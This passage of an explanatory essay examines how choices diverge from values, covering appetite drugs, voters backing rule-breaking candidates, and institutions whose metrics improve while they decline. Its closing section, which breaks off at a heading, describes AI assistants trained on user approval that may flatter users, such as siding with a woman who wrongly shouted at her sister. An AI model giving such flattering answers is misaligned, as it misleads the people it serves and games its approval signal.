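| Deposit at risk | Not measured | Not measured | 4.6 kg more lost at 16 weeks; no clear difference three months later |

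### Drugs that reduce appetite

GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. Drugs that imitate it, such as semaglutide, make people feel full sooner and crave food less. In a 20-week trial by Martin Friedrichsen and colleagues (2021), obese people were given a lunch where they could eat as much as they liked. Those taking semaglutide ate 35% fewer calories than those taking a placebo, though the drug changed neither the price of the food nor what they knew about it.

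Household spending changes too. *The No-Hunger Games*, by Hristakeva, Liaukonyte and Feler, combined surveys about GLP-1 use with purchase records from a large panel of American households. Within six months of someone starting a drug, their household spent about 5% less on groceries, 10% less on savoury snacks and 8% less at fast-food restaurants and cafés. When people stopped, spending returned to its old level, and their groceries became slightly less healthy than before they started. People who start these drugs may be trying to eat better anyway, so the drugs may not explain the whole change.

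People also regain much of the weight when they stop taking the drug. Louis Aronne and colleagues (2024) gave people tirzepatide, which imitates GLP-1 and a second gut hormone, for 36 weeks, and they lost an average of 20.9% of their weight. The researchers then switched half of them to a placebo without telling them. Over the next year, the placebo group's weight rose by 14%, while those still taking the drug lost another 5.5%.

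*In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (Witters, 2026) reports that 15% of American adults had tried such drugs for weight loss by July 2026. The drugs could explain the entire fall in Gallup's obesity rate only if almost a quarter of these people had dropped below a body mass index of 30 and stayed there. That is possible, but the similar timing does not prove it. Experts told FactCheck.org that there was little evidence that changes in diet or lifestyle explained the fall, and some thought the drugs might have contributed (*Kennedy Distorts Stat in Celebrating Obesity Drop*, 2026).

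Suppose a woman buys crisps in January, leaves them on the shelf in June after starting the drug, and buys them again in December after stopping it. An economist who infers preferences from purchases would have to say that her preferences changed twice. Another interpretation is that the drug took away a desire she already wished she didn't have. She asked for the prescription, paid for it and put up with nausea so that she would want less food. This is good evidence that she really wanted to eat less, though a rational addict might have done the same.

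The other interpretation is that the drug gave her a new want. She may now approve of eating less because food has lost its appeal, and some patients miss the pleasure of eating with friends. But her old appetite was also influenced from outside, by her genes and by food that companies had designed to be tempting, so knowing what caused a want doesn't tell us whether she endorses it.

What she wanted before treatment is better evidence, because the drug could not have influenced it, though other people could have. A patient who would be content with her weight if nobody insulted her for it objects to how people treat her, and making her thinner does not resolve that objection. Stopping the drug doesn't show that she prefers her old appetite either, since she may have stopped because of the price or the side effects. Researchers could ask patients which appetite they would rather have if the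 drug were free, both while they are taking it and several months after they stop. If a patient gives the same answer when food tempts her and when it does not, her answer probably doesn't depend on how hungry she is.

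## Do voters choose against the political principles they profess?

A vote is weaker evidence of what someone values than a choice of lunch is, because the result depends on how other people vote and a voter has to accept all of a candidate's policies together, including the ones she dislikes. If she votes for a politician who breaks rules she believes in, she may be acting against her principles, but there are other explanations. For example, she may want the politician's other policies enough to accept the rule-breaking.

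### What a vote leaves out

In an imaginary election, five people each vote for the party they agree with on most issues. The table shows which party's policy each of them prefers.

| Voter | Taxes | Immigration | Schools | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Red | Red | Blue | Red |
| Ben | Red | Blue | Red | Red |
| Cara | Blue | Red | Red | Red |
| Dev | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Eve | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |

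Red wins by three votes to two, yet on every issue three of the five voters prefer Blue's policy. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. A Red government that claimed most voters backed its tax policy would be wrong, even though nobody misled the voters and all five voted sensibly.

People cannot vote for an aim that no party has taken up. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of schools. Political pressure keeps attention on standardised test scores, so parties argue about how to raise them, and people who care more about producing creative citizens have nobody to vote for. Some people vote mainly to keep the opposing side out. Their votes count the same as those of enthusiastic supporters, so the winner cannot tell from the result how many voters like the programme.

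### When one vote hardly ever matters

Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin (2012) estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If a candidate's tariffs would cost a voter $1,000, the expected cost to her of voting for him is $1,000 divided by 60 million, or less than two thousandths of a cent. Even a slight pleasure in voting for him would outweigh that.

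In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argued that people often vote the way they cheer at a football match, to show whose side they are on. This theory of expressive voting does not imply that people vote against their principles. A rich woman who believes in helping the poor may vote for a tax rise that she would reject if the decision were hers alone. Her vote fits her principles better than her spending does, but it is poor evidence that she would give up money for them.

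Experiments have given mixed results. Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni (2009) found that people in laboratory elections were more likely to vote for the morally better option when their vote was less likely to decide the outcome. Jean-Robert Tyran (2004) found no such pattern when people voted on whether everyone should give money to charity.

The economist Bryan Caplan goes further in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). He argues that people like holding certain beliefs, such as that foreigners are to blame for unemployment, and keep them when being wrong has no consequences for them. A shopkeeper loses money if she misjudges her customers, but if she misjudges trade policy, her vote almost never changes the outcome, so she has no personal reason to correct the mistake. Caplan calls this "rational irrationality". Unlike expressive voters, who may know that a policy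 they vote for is bad, the voters he describes sincerely believe it is good.

Caplan's main evidence is a 1996 survey in which economists and the American public gave very different answers about trade, immigration and other economic questions. The gap remained after he adjusted for income and ideology. But even if the economists were right, this would show only that the public was mistaken, not that people held mistaken beliefs because they enjoyed them. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) came closer to testing that by offering Americans small payments for correct answers to factual questions about politics. The payments shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. People may have thought harder because mistakes now cost them money, as Caplan would predict, or they may have already known the truth and given the other answer to support their party.

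Voters may also care about other people. If a voter thinks a candidate's policies would be worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, a vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of bringing them about is worth $500 to the country. Edlin, Gelman and Noah Kaplan (2007) used this kind of calculation to argue that voting can be rational for people who are not selfish. It also gives such people a reason to vote carefully, though they gain almost nothing themselves.

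### Would voters punish a candidate who broke democratic rules?

More than 85% of Americans agree that democracy, whatever its problems, is better than any other form of government. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested what Americans would give up for democracy. In August and September 2018, 1,691 people from a nationally representative sample each made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The researchers randomly varied the candidates' party, policies, age, gender, race, profession and experience.

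Eleven of the choices followed the main design. In seven of these, one candidate had taken an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party, ignoring court rulings by judges the other party had appointed, or prosecuting journalists who accused the governor of misconduct. The other candidate had a harmless record, such as serving on a committee that set the legislature's schedule. In the remaining four, both candidates had harmless records. The descriptions avoided loaded terms such as "voter suppression", so participants had to judge for themselves whether a position was undemocratic. One to three weeks earlier, the vast majority had correctly rated these practices as undemocratic.

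An undemocratic position reduced a candidate's share of the vote from 50% to 38.3%. When the candidates came from different parties, 63.1% of participants chose their own party's candidate if neither candidate had taken an undemocratic position, and 54.8% did so if their own candidate had. So only about 13% of the participants who would otherwise have voted for their party's candidate abandoned him (8.3 ÷ 63.1). Participants were stricter with the other party's candidate, who lost 34% of those who would otherwise have crossed party lines to vote for him.

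Graham and Svolik assigned policies to candidates at random, so some candidates were unrealistic, such as Republicans to the left of their Democratic opponents. The penalty shrank as the researchers limited the analysis to more realistic contests.

| Contests included | Votes lost (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.7 | 10.0 to 13.5 |
| Democrat against Republican | 10.4 | 8.1 to 12.7 |
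| As above, and with different policies | 7.3 | 4.3 to 10.4 |
| As above, and with the Republican further right on both issues | 3.5 | −2.6 to 9.5 |

The last estimate is the most relevant to real elections but the least certain, and the true penalty could be zero. If the estimate is right, breaking a rule would change the gap between the candidates by about seven percentage points. In 2016, only 5.1% of US House districts had a margin that small.

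Graham and Svolik's model explains how people who value democracy can vote this way. With one policy issue, a voter's payoff from a candidate is

payoff = −*a*(*x* − *y*)² − *δM*

Here *x* is the policy she wants, *y* is the candidate's policy and *a* is how much she cares about the issue. *M* is 1 if the candidate is undemocratic and 0 if not, and *δ* is how much she cares about whether the candidate is democratic. Suppose policies run from 0 to 1, she wants 0.8, *a* is 1 and *δ* is 0.1. If an undemocratic candidate offers 0.7 and a democratic one offers 0.3, her payoffs are −0.11 and −0.25, so she votes for the undemocratic one. If they offer 0.55 and 0.45, her payoffs are −0.16 and −0.12, so she votes for the democratic one. She cares about democracy equally in both elections, but in the first she would have to give up much more on policy to vote for the democratic candidate.

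A person who calls democracy essential but votes for a rule-breaker is therefore not necessarily acting against her values, because she has other values too. Her vote conflicts with her values only if, on reflection, she would have given democracy more weight, which the experiment did not measure. The choices were also hypothetical, which makes them closer to survey answers than to real votes.

On the eve of a May 2017 election for Montana's only House seat, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a *Guardian* reporter who was questioning him about health care. Officials had already received more than 90% of the absentee ballots, so few absentee voters could react. As a check, Graham and Svolik compared how absentee and election-day votes had shifted since November 2016 in 87 precincts. The assault lowered Gianforte's support among election-day voters by about 3.6 percentage points,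 but he still won by 50.2% to 44.1%.

Their estimates imply a loss of about eight points in precincts that were evenly split in 2016, five points where Republicans won 60% of the vote, and no loss where they won about 76%. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have shifted in the same way. Some voters may also have objected to the violence rather than to an attack on the free press.

### Do voters know that a rule has been broken?

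Later experiments have found the same pattern elsewhere. In March 2026, Svolik told the podcaster Justin Kempf (*Milan Svolik Asks*) that he had run such experiments in about 20 countries and had found almost no country, or even group within one, that rewarded undemocratic candidates. Scoggins (2022, *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?*) combined earlier experiments and also found that voters reliably punish undemocratic behaviour on average, but warned that the average hides an important subset of contests. In a Polish experiment close to a presidential election, Jacob (2024, *Citizens as a democratic safeguard?*) found that people firmly disliked attacks on electoral institutions, even by their own side, but did not change their vote.

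Researchers disagree about whether voters realise when they are choosing against democracy. Svolik thinks most of them knowingly trade it for other things they want. Krishnarajan (2022), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, argues that they avoid facing this trade-off by changing their idea of what is democratic. In survey experiments in the United States and 22 democracies, people found reasons to call undemocratic behaviour democratic when it served policies they wanted, and they saw lawful behaviour as undemocratic when it served policies they opposed.

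Svolik tries to rule this out by first asking people about practices in an unnamed foreign country. If someone calls prosecuting journalists undemocratic there and 15 minutes later votes for a candidate who proposes it, he concludes that she knew what she was voting for. But Krishnarajan claims that people's judgement changes once their own side stands to gain, and we cannot detect that by asking about a foreign country. It would be better to ask again about the candidate's proposal immediately after the vote, although people might then answer in a way that justifies their choice.

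Some voters disagree about what democracy means. In *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding*, Wunsch, Jacob and Derksen (2025) distinguished Poles with a liberal view of democracy, which includes independent courts and minority rights, from those who think that whatever the majority supports is democratic. The more committed people were to the liberal view, the more harshly they punished candidates who departed from it. A voter with the majoritarian view who backs a government against the courts may be following her principles. Others may not see where a change is leading. The political scientist Clayton finds that citizens are poor at anticipating authoritarian power grabs.

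People can vote for a practice they hate, such as gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. Svolik says that almost everyone condemns it when asked directly. Yet Californians approved a gerrymander in a referendum, on the argument that they had to counter Republican gerrymanders in other states. Like the hockey players who played without helmets, many of them would probably have preferred a rule that bound both sides.

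### Two accounts of populism

Populist politicians claim to speak for ordinary people against a corrupt elite. Edelman's 2021 list includes populism among the cases where people's choices differ from their values. On this temptation account, anger, false claims and the small consequences of any one mistaken vote draw people into choices they would reject on reflection. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly that people's raw preferences often reproduce the failures they say they want to escape.

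According to the grievance account, people vote for populists as a considered complaint that institutions ignore people like them. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 American policy questions and found that average citizens had little or no influence independent of the wishes of the rich and of interest groups. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich agree on about 90% of policies, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2018) found that western European regions more exposed to Chinese imports shifted further towards nationalist and radical-right parties. This suggests a real economic grievance, but it doesn't show that voters had thought carefully about which party would help.

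The evidence on false claims supports parts of both accounts. During the 2017 French presidential campaign, Oscar Barrera and colleagues (2020) showed some of 2,480 people misleading statements about immigration by Marine Le Pen, the candidate of the populist right. The statements made people more likely to say they would vote for her, as the temptation account predicts. But correcting the figures improved people's knowledge without reducing their support for her, so false beliefs about those figures were probably not the main reason they supported her.

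Voters' later regret is hard to interpret. In a YouGov poll in January 2025, 18% of Britons who had voted to leave the European Union said it had been the wrong decision, while about two-thirds still thought it was right. Those who regretted their vote may have voted impulsively, or they may have made a reasonable choice that turned out badly.

Support for populism is also different from support for breaking democratic rules. Gidron, Margalit and colleagues (2025), in *Why masses support democratic backsliding*, surveyed the same Israelis before and after their government announced a plan to weaken the courts. Attachment to the leader and hostility towards political opponents, rather than populist attitudes, best explained who supported the plan.

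Researchers could test the two accounts by giving populist voters balanced information and several days to discuss it, then letting them choose privately among three candidates: the populist, a mainstream politician, and one who shares the populist's policies but doesn't attack elites and courts. People who switched to the mainstream candidate would support the temptation account, and those who stayed with the populist would support the grievance account. Those who chose the third candidate would have a considered grievance that they previously had no better way to express. Researchers could also check whether populist support falls when a government addresses the grievance. The answer may well differ between voters.

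### Can information or discussion change political choices?

In the Strengthening Democracy megastudy, Jan Voelkel and colleagues (2024) tested 25 short online treatments on 32,059 American partisans. Most reduced hostility towards the other party, by up to about 10 points on a 100-point scale, far more than the two points from moving hostile posts down people's feeds on X. Only six treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices, by up to about six points. The most effective ones corrected people's beliefs about the other side or warned of democratic collapse. Two weeks later the effects were weaker, though some remained. Voelkel and colleagues asked participants about their support for undemocratic candidates but did not observe real votes.

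Correcting people's beliefs about the other side makes sense if they break rules because they expect their opponents to. Alia Braley and colleagues (2023) found that Americans became less willing to undermine democratic norms after learning that their opponents valued democracy more than they had thought. FORRT's *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* records a successful replication in Germany, where willingness fell from 0.25 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. But James Druckman (2023) reported that such corrections do not robustly reduce support for undemocratic practices. They also work only while the reassurance is true, since accurate information could make people more willing to retaliate if the other side really is gerrymandering.

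AI can help groups find positions their members share. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind built the "Habermas Machine" for this purpose. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them and presents the one with the broadest predicted support. The members criticise it, and the model revises it. In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the model's statements 56% of the time to those of human mediators, who were other participants rather than professionals. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The researchers did not measure whether anyone later voted differently.

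Conversations can improve without changing people's opinions. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) had an AI assistant suggest more polite or understanding ways to phrase messages in online arguments about gun control. People's conversations improved but their views on guns stayed the same, which is a good result for anyone who already held a considered view.

Longer discussion has had larger effects. In September 2019, "America in One Room" brought 523 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend. They read balanced briefings, talked in moderated small groups and questioned experts. James Fishkin and colleagues (2021) compared them with a control group of 844. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return legally fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Each side's warmth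 towards the other also rose by more than ten points on a 100-point scale.

In a follow-up about a year later, Fishkin and colleagues (2024) found that participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they said they had voted in 2020. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement, such as following the campaign more closely. This is rare evidence that deliberation can affect votes, but it relies on self-reports, and people willing to spend a weekend discussing policy may be unusually open to persuasion. Nor is a changed vote necessarily closer to a person's values. To find out, the researchers would have to ask participants whether they endorsed their earlier or later opinion, and why.

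### From citizens' assemblies to law

A citizens' assembly goes further by asking randomly chosen people to recommend a policy. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017, and 64% of members voted to allow it for any reason. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters removed the constitutional ban. The similar figures suggest that the assembly's judgement was close to the public's, but the assembly may not have changed many votes, because Irish opinion had been moving towards legal abortion for years.

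In March 2024, 68% of Irish voters rejected an amendment on the family and 74% rejected one on care, although a citizens' assembly had recommended changing those parts of the constitution. The government had not used the assembly's wording, so voters may have disliked the text more than the idea.

In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 randomly chosen citizens spent most of 2004 studying electoral systems and recommended a new one by 146 votes to 7. In a referendum the next year, 57.7% of voters agreed, just short of the 60% the government required. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39%. Most voters had not spent months studying the question, so the assembly's vote may be better evidence of what voters would have chosen on reflection. But the assembly's members were unelected, and a government that followed their advice after the second referendum would have overruled a clear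 majority.

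## How can institutions decline while their numbers improve?

Schools, universities and news websites get new numbers every year, or even every minute, and those numbers can improve while the institution gets worse at its job. Researchers can test for institutional decline if they define it as an institution keeping up its measured output while doing less of what its members and the public think it is for. To establish decline, they need the institution's own figures, evidence of what people think its purpose is, and a separate measure of how well it serves that purpose.

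Suppose a teacher has five hours of maths lessons a week. An hour of ordinary teaching adds 2 points to her pupils' knowledge and 2 to their test scores. An hour of drilling on old test questions adds 1 point to their knowledge but 3 to their scores.

| How she uses the five hours | What pupils know | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Five hours of teaching | 10 | 10 |
| Three of teaching, two of drilling | 8 | 12 |
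| Three of teaching, two wasted | 6 | 6 |

If a teacher gives up two hours of teaching for drilling, her school declines while reporting record scores, because her pupils have learned less. Suppose a colleague used to waste two hours and now spends them drilling. Her pupils' scores have doubled, but they know only a third more than before, so the scores overstate a real improvement. Both classes now score 12, so no one can tell from the scores which teacher got worse.

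People inside an institution can help identify its purpose. Edelman suggests asking someone whether she would be glad to have a clone do a task for her. A scientist who would let the clone chase citations but keep the experiments for herself probably thinks science is about the experiments. The test is imperfect, because she might also give the clone the dull but necessary work of checking other people's data.

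### Falling trust is a separate matter

An average of 27% of Americans have "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in each of 14 major institutions, one point above the 2023 record low, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (2026). Jones's *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (2026) reports that trust in the federal government and in each of its three branches had reached record lows by October 2026. This pattern is not worldwide. FOX 29's *New poll shows where global confidence in key institutions stands* describes Gallup surveys in which median confidence in the military, courts, elections and banks was higher than 20 years earlier.

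Trust in an institution can change even when its work stays the same. In 2025, after the presidency changed hands, Gallup found that Republicans' average confidence in nine American institutions had risen by nine points and Democrats' had fallen by five. Both groups were rating the same institutions, so much of the change probably reflected who was in power. False numbers can also lead people to trust an institution. In 2009, after years of rising test scores, an association of school administrators named Atlanta's schools chief the national superintendent of the year. Two years later, state investigators reported cheating at 44 of the 56 Atlanta schools they examined.

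### How a wish turns into revenue

Edelman and colleagues describe institutions as a "stack" in which people at each level know about the public only through figures from the level below. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, but the recommender system records her engagement, the company reports daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue.

Suppose one version of an app helps a woman spend 20 minutes arranging dinner with an old friend, and another keeps her reading strangers' arguments for 40 minutes. The system records how long she spends on the app but not the dinner, and the company counts one daily user either way. If it shows an advert every two minutes and earns a cent for each, it makes 10 cents from the first version and 20 from the second. Investors would choose the second version, and they couldn't learn from their figures that she preferred the first.

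Targets then pass back down the stack. An engineer who finds a better measure of connection may have to drop it if it lowers revenue. Governments could change the incentives, but Edelman and colleagues point out that regulation takes years or decades while technology changes quickly. They would rather pass richer descriptions of people's values up the stack. They do not measure how much information the present system loses. Revenue is also not always a bad guide, since demoting trashy videos eventually raised YouTube's watch time.

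### Campbell's law and value capture

In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. This became known as Campbell's law.

The sociologist Jerome Skolnick (1966) described both effects in police departments under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes. Officers could improve the figure by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They also helped burglars get lighter sentences in return for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed. These practices made the figures less accurate and justice worse. Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal, so his law predicts the direction of the damage but not its size.

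The police officers may have kept their old values and just responded to rewards. *Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), is about cases where the values themselves change. It sets three conditions. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings offer a simplified version, usually a number. They then let that version, unaltered, dominate their decisions. For example, a relative of Nguyen's went on holiday with two friends who wore step counters and wouldn't go to the opera with her because it involved too few steps.

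Nguyen uses law schools to distinguish value capture from bad incentives. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that many American law schools gave up distinctive missions, such as serving poor local communities, after *US News & World Report* began ranking them. A lower rank meant fewer donations and applicants, so administrators may have given up these missions reluctantly. But most applicants seemed to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake. Ending the financial penalty for a lower rank would free administrators to pursue other goals, but it would not change what those applicants want. However, the evidence about applicants comes largely from online discussions, where it can be hard to tell whether someone cares about rank for its own sake or because employers care about it.

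Surveys can miss value capture because an academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth, yet judge the success of each of her papers by its citation count. Nguyen calls this "application capture". He accepts some uses of numbers. Someone who counts her steps for three months, then asks whether she feels healthier and is prepared to throw the counter away, is still in charge of her own values.

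### School tests

American states test nearly all their pupils in certain grades, and schools can face consequences for poor results. The federal government gives a separate test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), to a sample of pupils in each state. Schools gain little from doing well on it, so researchers use it to check the states' results.

*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared results on state tests and NAEP from 2009 to 2024, leaving out periods when a state changed its test or its standards. On average, state results rose by 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP results every two years. If that continued for ten years in a state with flat NAEP scores, the average pupil would appear to move from the 50th percentile to the 60th on the state's own test. In practice, states often change their tests, which interrupts the trend.

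Some of the gap may be harmless, because state tests cover what each state asks its schools to teach. But older studies suggest that pupils often learn the test rather than the subject. Daniel Koretz and colleagues (1991) studied a school district that replaced its maths test. Average scores dropped by about half a school year, then recovered within four years as teachers got used to the new test. When the researchers gave pupils the old test, they scored about half a year below earlier pupils who had taken it when the district still used it.

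Jacob's *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (2007) also reports considerable score inflation in several states. The polemical *Dan Koretz's Big Con* accepts that inflation is real and common but disputes that high stakes cause it. An earlier study by Jacob (2005) found evidence that they do. When Chicago began holding back pupils who failed and putting weak schools on probation, scores on the test used for these decisions rose sharply. Younger pupils made no such gains on a low-stakes state test, and schools shifted time away from science and social studies.

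These studies are stronger evidence that score gains exaggerated gains in learning than that schools declined. In many places pupils may have learned somewhat more while their scores rose much more, like the pupils of the teacher who stopped wasting time. The shift away from science and social studies is closer to decline, because parents presumably want their children to learn those subjects too.

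Audits can catch the worst abuses. In 2002 Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt helped Chicago retest more than 100 classes under close supervision. Scores fell by more than a full grade level in classes with suspicious answer patterns, while classes chosen at random did about as well as before. The audit gave the city grounds for disciplining teachers and more accurate scores, but it did not measure whether pupils learned more afterwards.

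### Papers and citations

Universities often hire and promote scientists partly on how much they publish and how often others cite their work. By these measures, science is thriving. Mark Hanson and colleagues (2024) estimated that scientists published about 47% more papers in 2022 than in 2016, while the number of scientists grew far more slowly.

The papers are not always reliable. In 2015 a large group of researchers, the Open Science Collaboration, repeated 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) looked at findings from psychology, economics and general science journals that others had tried to repeat. Papers whose findings failed to replicate were cited more than papers whose findings held up, perhaps because surprising claims are more interesting and more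 often wrong. A university that promotes people for their citations may therefore be rewarding less reliable work.

This still does not show that science has declined. Nobody repeated a comparable set of studies from the 1950s, so psychology may have been just as unreliable before anyone counted citations. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how research changed in Australia after the government began to pay universities partly for the number of papers they published. Linda Butler (2003) found that the number of papers grew fastest in less-cited journals. Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues (2017) found in a reanalysis that the average impact of Australian papers had improved. Both studies judged quality by citations, so neither shows whether the research became more accurate.

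Reformers have mostly tried to change how institutions judge scientists. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, published in 2013, recommends against judging a paper's quality by its journal's average citations. Hundreds of organisations promised in a 2022 European agreement to rely mainly on expert judgement. There is no good evidence yet that either has made research more reliable.

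Changing when journals decide what to publish has a clearer effect. For a "registered report", a journal accepts or rejects a study based on its question and methods, before anyone knows the result. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Scientists may choose this format for their riskier ideas, which would explain part of the difference. But an author whose paper has already been accepted also has much less reason to hide a disappointing result or present it as a success.

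### Local news that people value but do not buy

Newsrooms can watch readers' clicks minute by minute. Angela Lee, Seth Lewis and Matthew Powers (2014) tracked American newspaper websites and found that clicks influenced where editors later placed stories. Nguyen's examples of value capture include newspapers that pursue page views over their own sense of what is newsworthy. But an editor who needs advertising money may know exactly what she is giving up.

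People's choices about local news seem to differ from what they say they value. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 85% of Americans said local news outlets were at least somewhat important to the well-being of their community, but only 15% had paid for local news in the past year. Lack of information could be part of the reason, since 63% thought their local outlets were doing well financially, even though more than a third of American newspapers had closed since 2005.

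People also have a reason not to pay for reporting that they value. Suppose a reporter costs a town of 10,000 households $80,000 a year, or $8 each, and saves each household $20 in taxes by exposing waste. A household gets its $20 whether or not it pays the $8. If every household leaves others to pay, the reporter loses her job and each household is $12 worse off than if all had paid. Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy (2020) found that after a local newspaper closed, local governments paid 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more interest on their borrowing. On a debt of $100 million, that is $50,000 to $110,000 a year. Gao, Lee and Murphy suggest that lenders worry more about waste when no local newspaper is watching the government.

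Price is not the only obstacle, however. Daniel Hopkins and Tori Gorton (2024) offered free online subscriptions to leading state newspapers to 2,529 people in Pennsylvania, and only 44 accepted. Some of the others may care less about such news than they would tell a pollster. But people can also want a newspaper to exist without wanting to use it themselves, as with a fire brigade, and neither clicks nor subscriptions measure that.

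Traffic figures are probably not the main reason that local news has declined. Milena Djourelova, Ruben Durante and Gregory Martin (2024) studied the arrival of Craigslist, a website that offered free classified adverts. Newspapers that had depended on these adverts cut more staff and then covered politics less. A surviving news website that gains readers by replacing council reporters with celebrity stories fits the definition of decline behind good numbers, but a local paper that shuts after losing its advertisers does not.

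Some publishers now judge articles by how many readers subscribe after reading them. This rewards work that people think is worth paying for, but it also keeps that work from people who do not pay. Nobody has shown that the change leaves the public better informed or local government better run.

### Where favours and bribes are normal

Teachers who drill and editors who chase clicks usually have some choice. People are harder to judge in places where nearly everyone needs favours to get by. Kazeev and Phan argue that using connections there is a rational response to bad institutions and also keeps those institutions going. The numbers below show how well off a job applicant would be in such a place.

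| | No other applicant uses connections | All the others do |
|---|---|---|
| She applies on merit | 10 | 2 |
| She uses connections | 9 | 5 |

She does best by doing what everyone else does, whether that is applying on merit or using connections. If a share *s* of the others use connections and her payoffs change linearly with *s*, she gets 10 − 8*s* on merit and 9 − 4*s* through connections. Connections are better once *s* exceeds a quarter. A campaign that cuts the use of connections from 90% of applicants to 50% will therefore fail, because those who stopped will do better by starting again. Like the hockey players who skated without helmets, she is adapting to what others do and may not approve of it.

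Kazeev and Phan support the argument with surveys. In Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said that people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, the Arabic word for personal connections. In a 2019 survey by the campaign group Transparency International, 54% of people in Lebanon, 39% in Palestine and 25% in Jordan had used *wasta* to get public services. Even in the richer European Union, 68% of people agreed that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain services.

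These figures fit the claim that people adapt, but most of them measure what people believe others do, not whether anyone disapproves. Fewer than half of people in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is "never justifiable", which suggests that many do not disapprove. But only the lowest answer on the ten-point scale meant "never", so the others include people who think bribery is almost always wrong. Still, some people probably do approve. Kazeev and Phan allow for this, because they think that habits formed under bad institutions can turn into values. If that happens, neither people's behavior nor their stated views would show what they would want under better institutions.

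Evidence from New York suggests that such habits outlast the circumstances that produced them. Until 2002, diplomats there could ignore parking fines without penalty. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) found that diplomats from more corrupt countries left far more fines unpaid, although all of them faced the same rules. When the city gained the power to take away their special number plates, unpaid fines quickly fell by about 98%.

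Other people's expectations can be as powerful as the law. U4's *Anti-corruption through a social norms lens* explains that officials and citizens may continue corrupt practices because they fear social punishment for stopping. An official who refuses to find a job for his cousin may lose his family's support, whatever he thinks of nepotism. A survey could distinguish people who approve of using connections from those who have only adapted to it by asking them privately whether they would accept a rule that stopped everyone, including themselves, from using connections.

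Audits reduced theft in at least one such setting, the more than 600 Indonesian village road projects that Benjamin Olken (2007) studied. The share of spending that went missing was eight percentage points lower when officials knew a government audit was certain than when the chance was 4%. But project officials facing a certain audit also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, as Campbell's law would lead us to expect, because auditors find it harder to object to a relative on the payroll than to missing gravel.

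### What numbers can reveal

Institutions can also fail when they don't rely on numbers, and insiders then find the failure easy to deny. In a 1997 study, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold compared the scores that reviewers at the Swedish Medical Research Council had given fellowship applicants with the applicants' publications and citations. A woman had to be about two and a half times as productive as the average man to get the same score for competence, and applicants with ties to a committee member got higher scores than their records explained. Publication counts are a crude measure of a scientist, but here expert judgement was worse, and the counts exposed its flaws. This is a reason for caution about reforms that would replace numbers with the opinions of colleagues.

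Testing has also helped some pupils. Dee and Jacob (2011) studied the No Child Left Behind Act, an American law that from 2002 made states test pupils every year and penalise schools with poor results. They compared states that already had similar rules with states that did not. By 2007 the law had raised nine- and ten-year-olds' maths scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on their reading. The scores came from NAEP, a national test on which schools had little reason to inflate results, so the pupils had probably learned more maths.

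NAEP works as a check partly because little depends on its results. If a government began to pay schools according to their NAEP results, teachers would have a reason to drill for that test as well. But NAEP is imprecise, because it samples only about 1,750 pupils for each state, subject and grade. Reardon and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in states' two-year changes on NAEP is noise. State tests are more precise, but their results are inflated. The researchers get better estimates by correcting the state results for their usual inflation and combining them with NAEP's, so inflated results can still be useful when there are uninflated ones to compare them with.

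## Do AI assistants trained on user approval repeat the problem?

The companies behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train their models partly on how much people approve of an answer just after reading it. Approval is useful evidence, because people tend to reject answers that are unclear or obviously wrong. But this measure, too, can improve while the service gets worse. A woman who asks whether she was right to shout at her sister may approve most of the answer that takes her side, even if she was wrong.

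### How approval becomes a training signal

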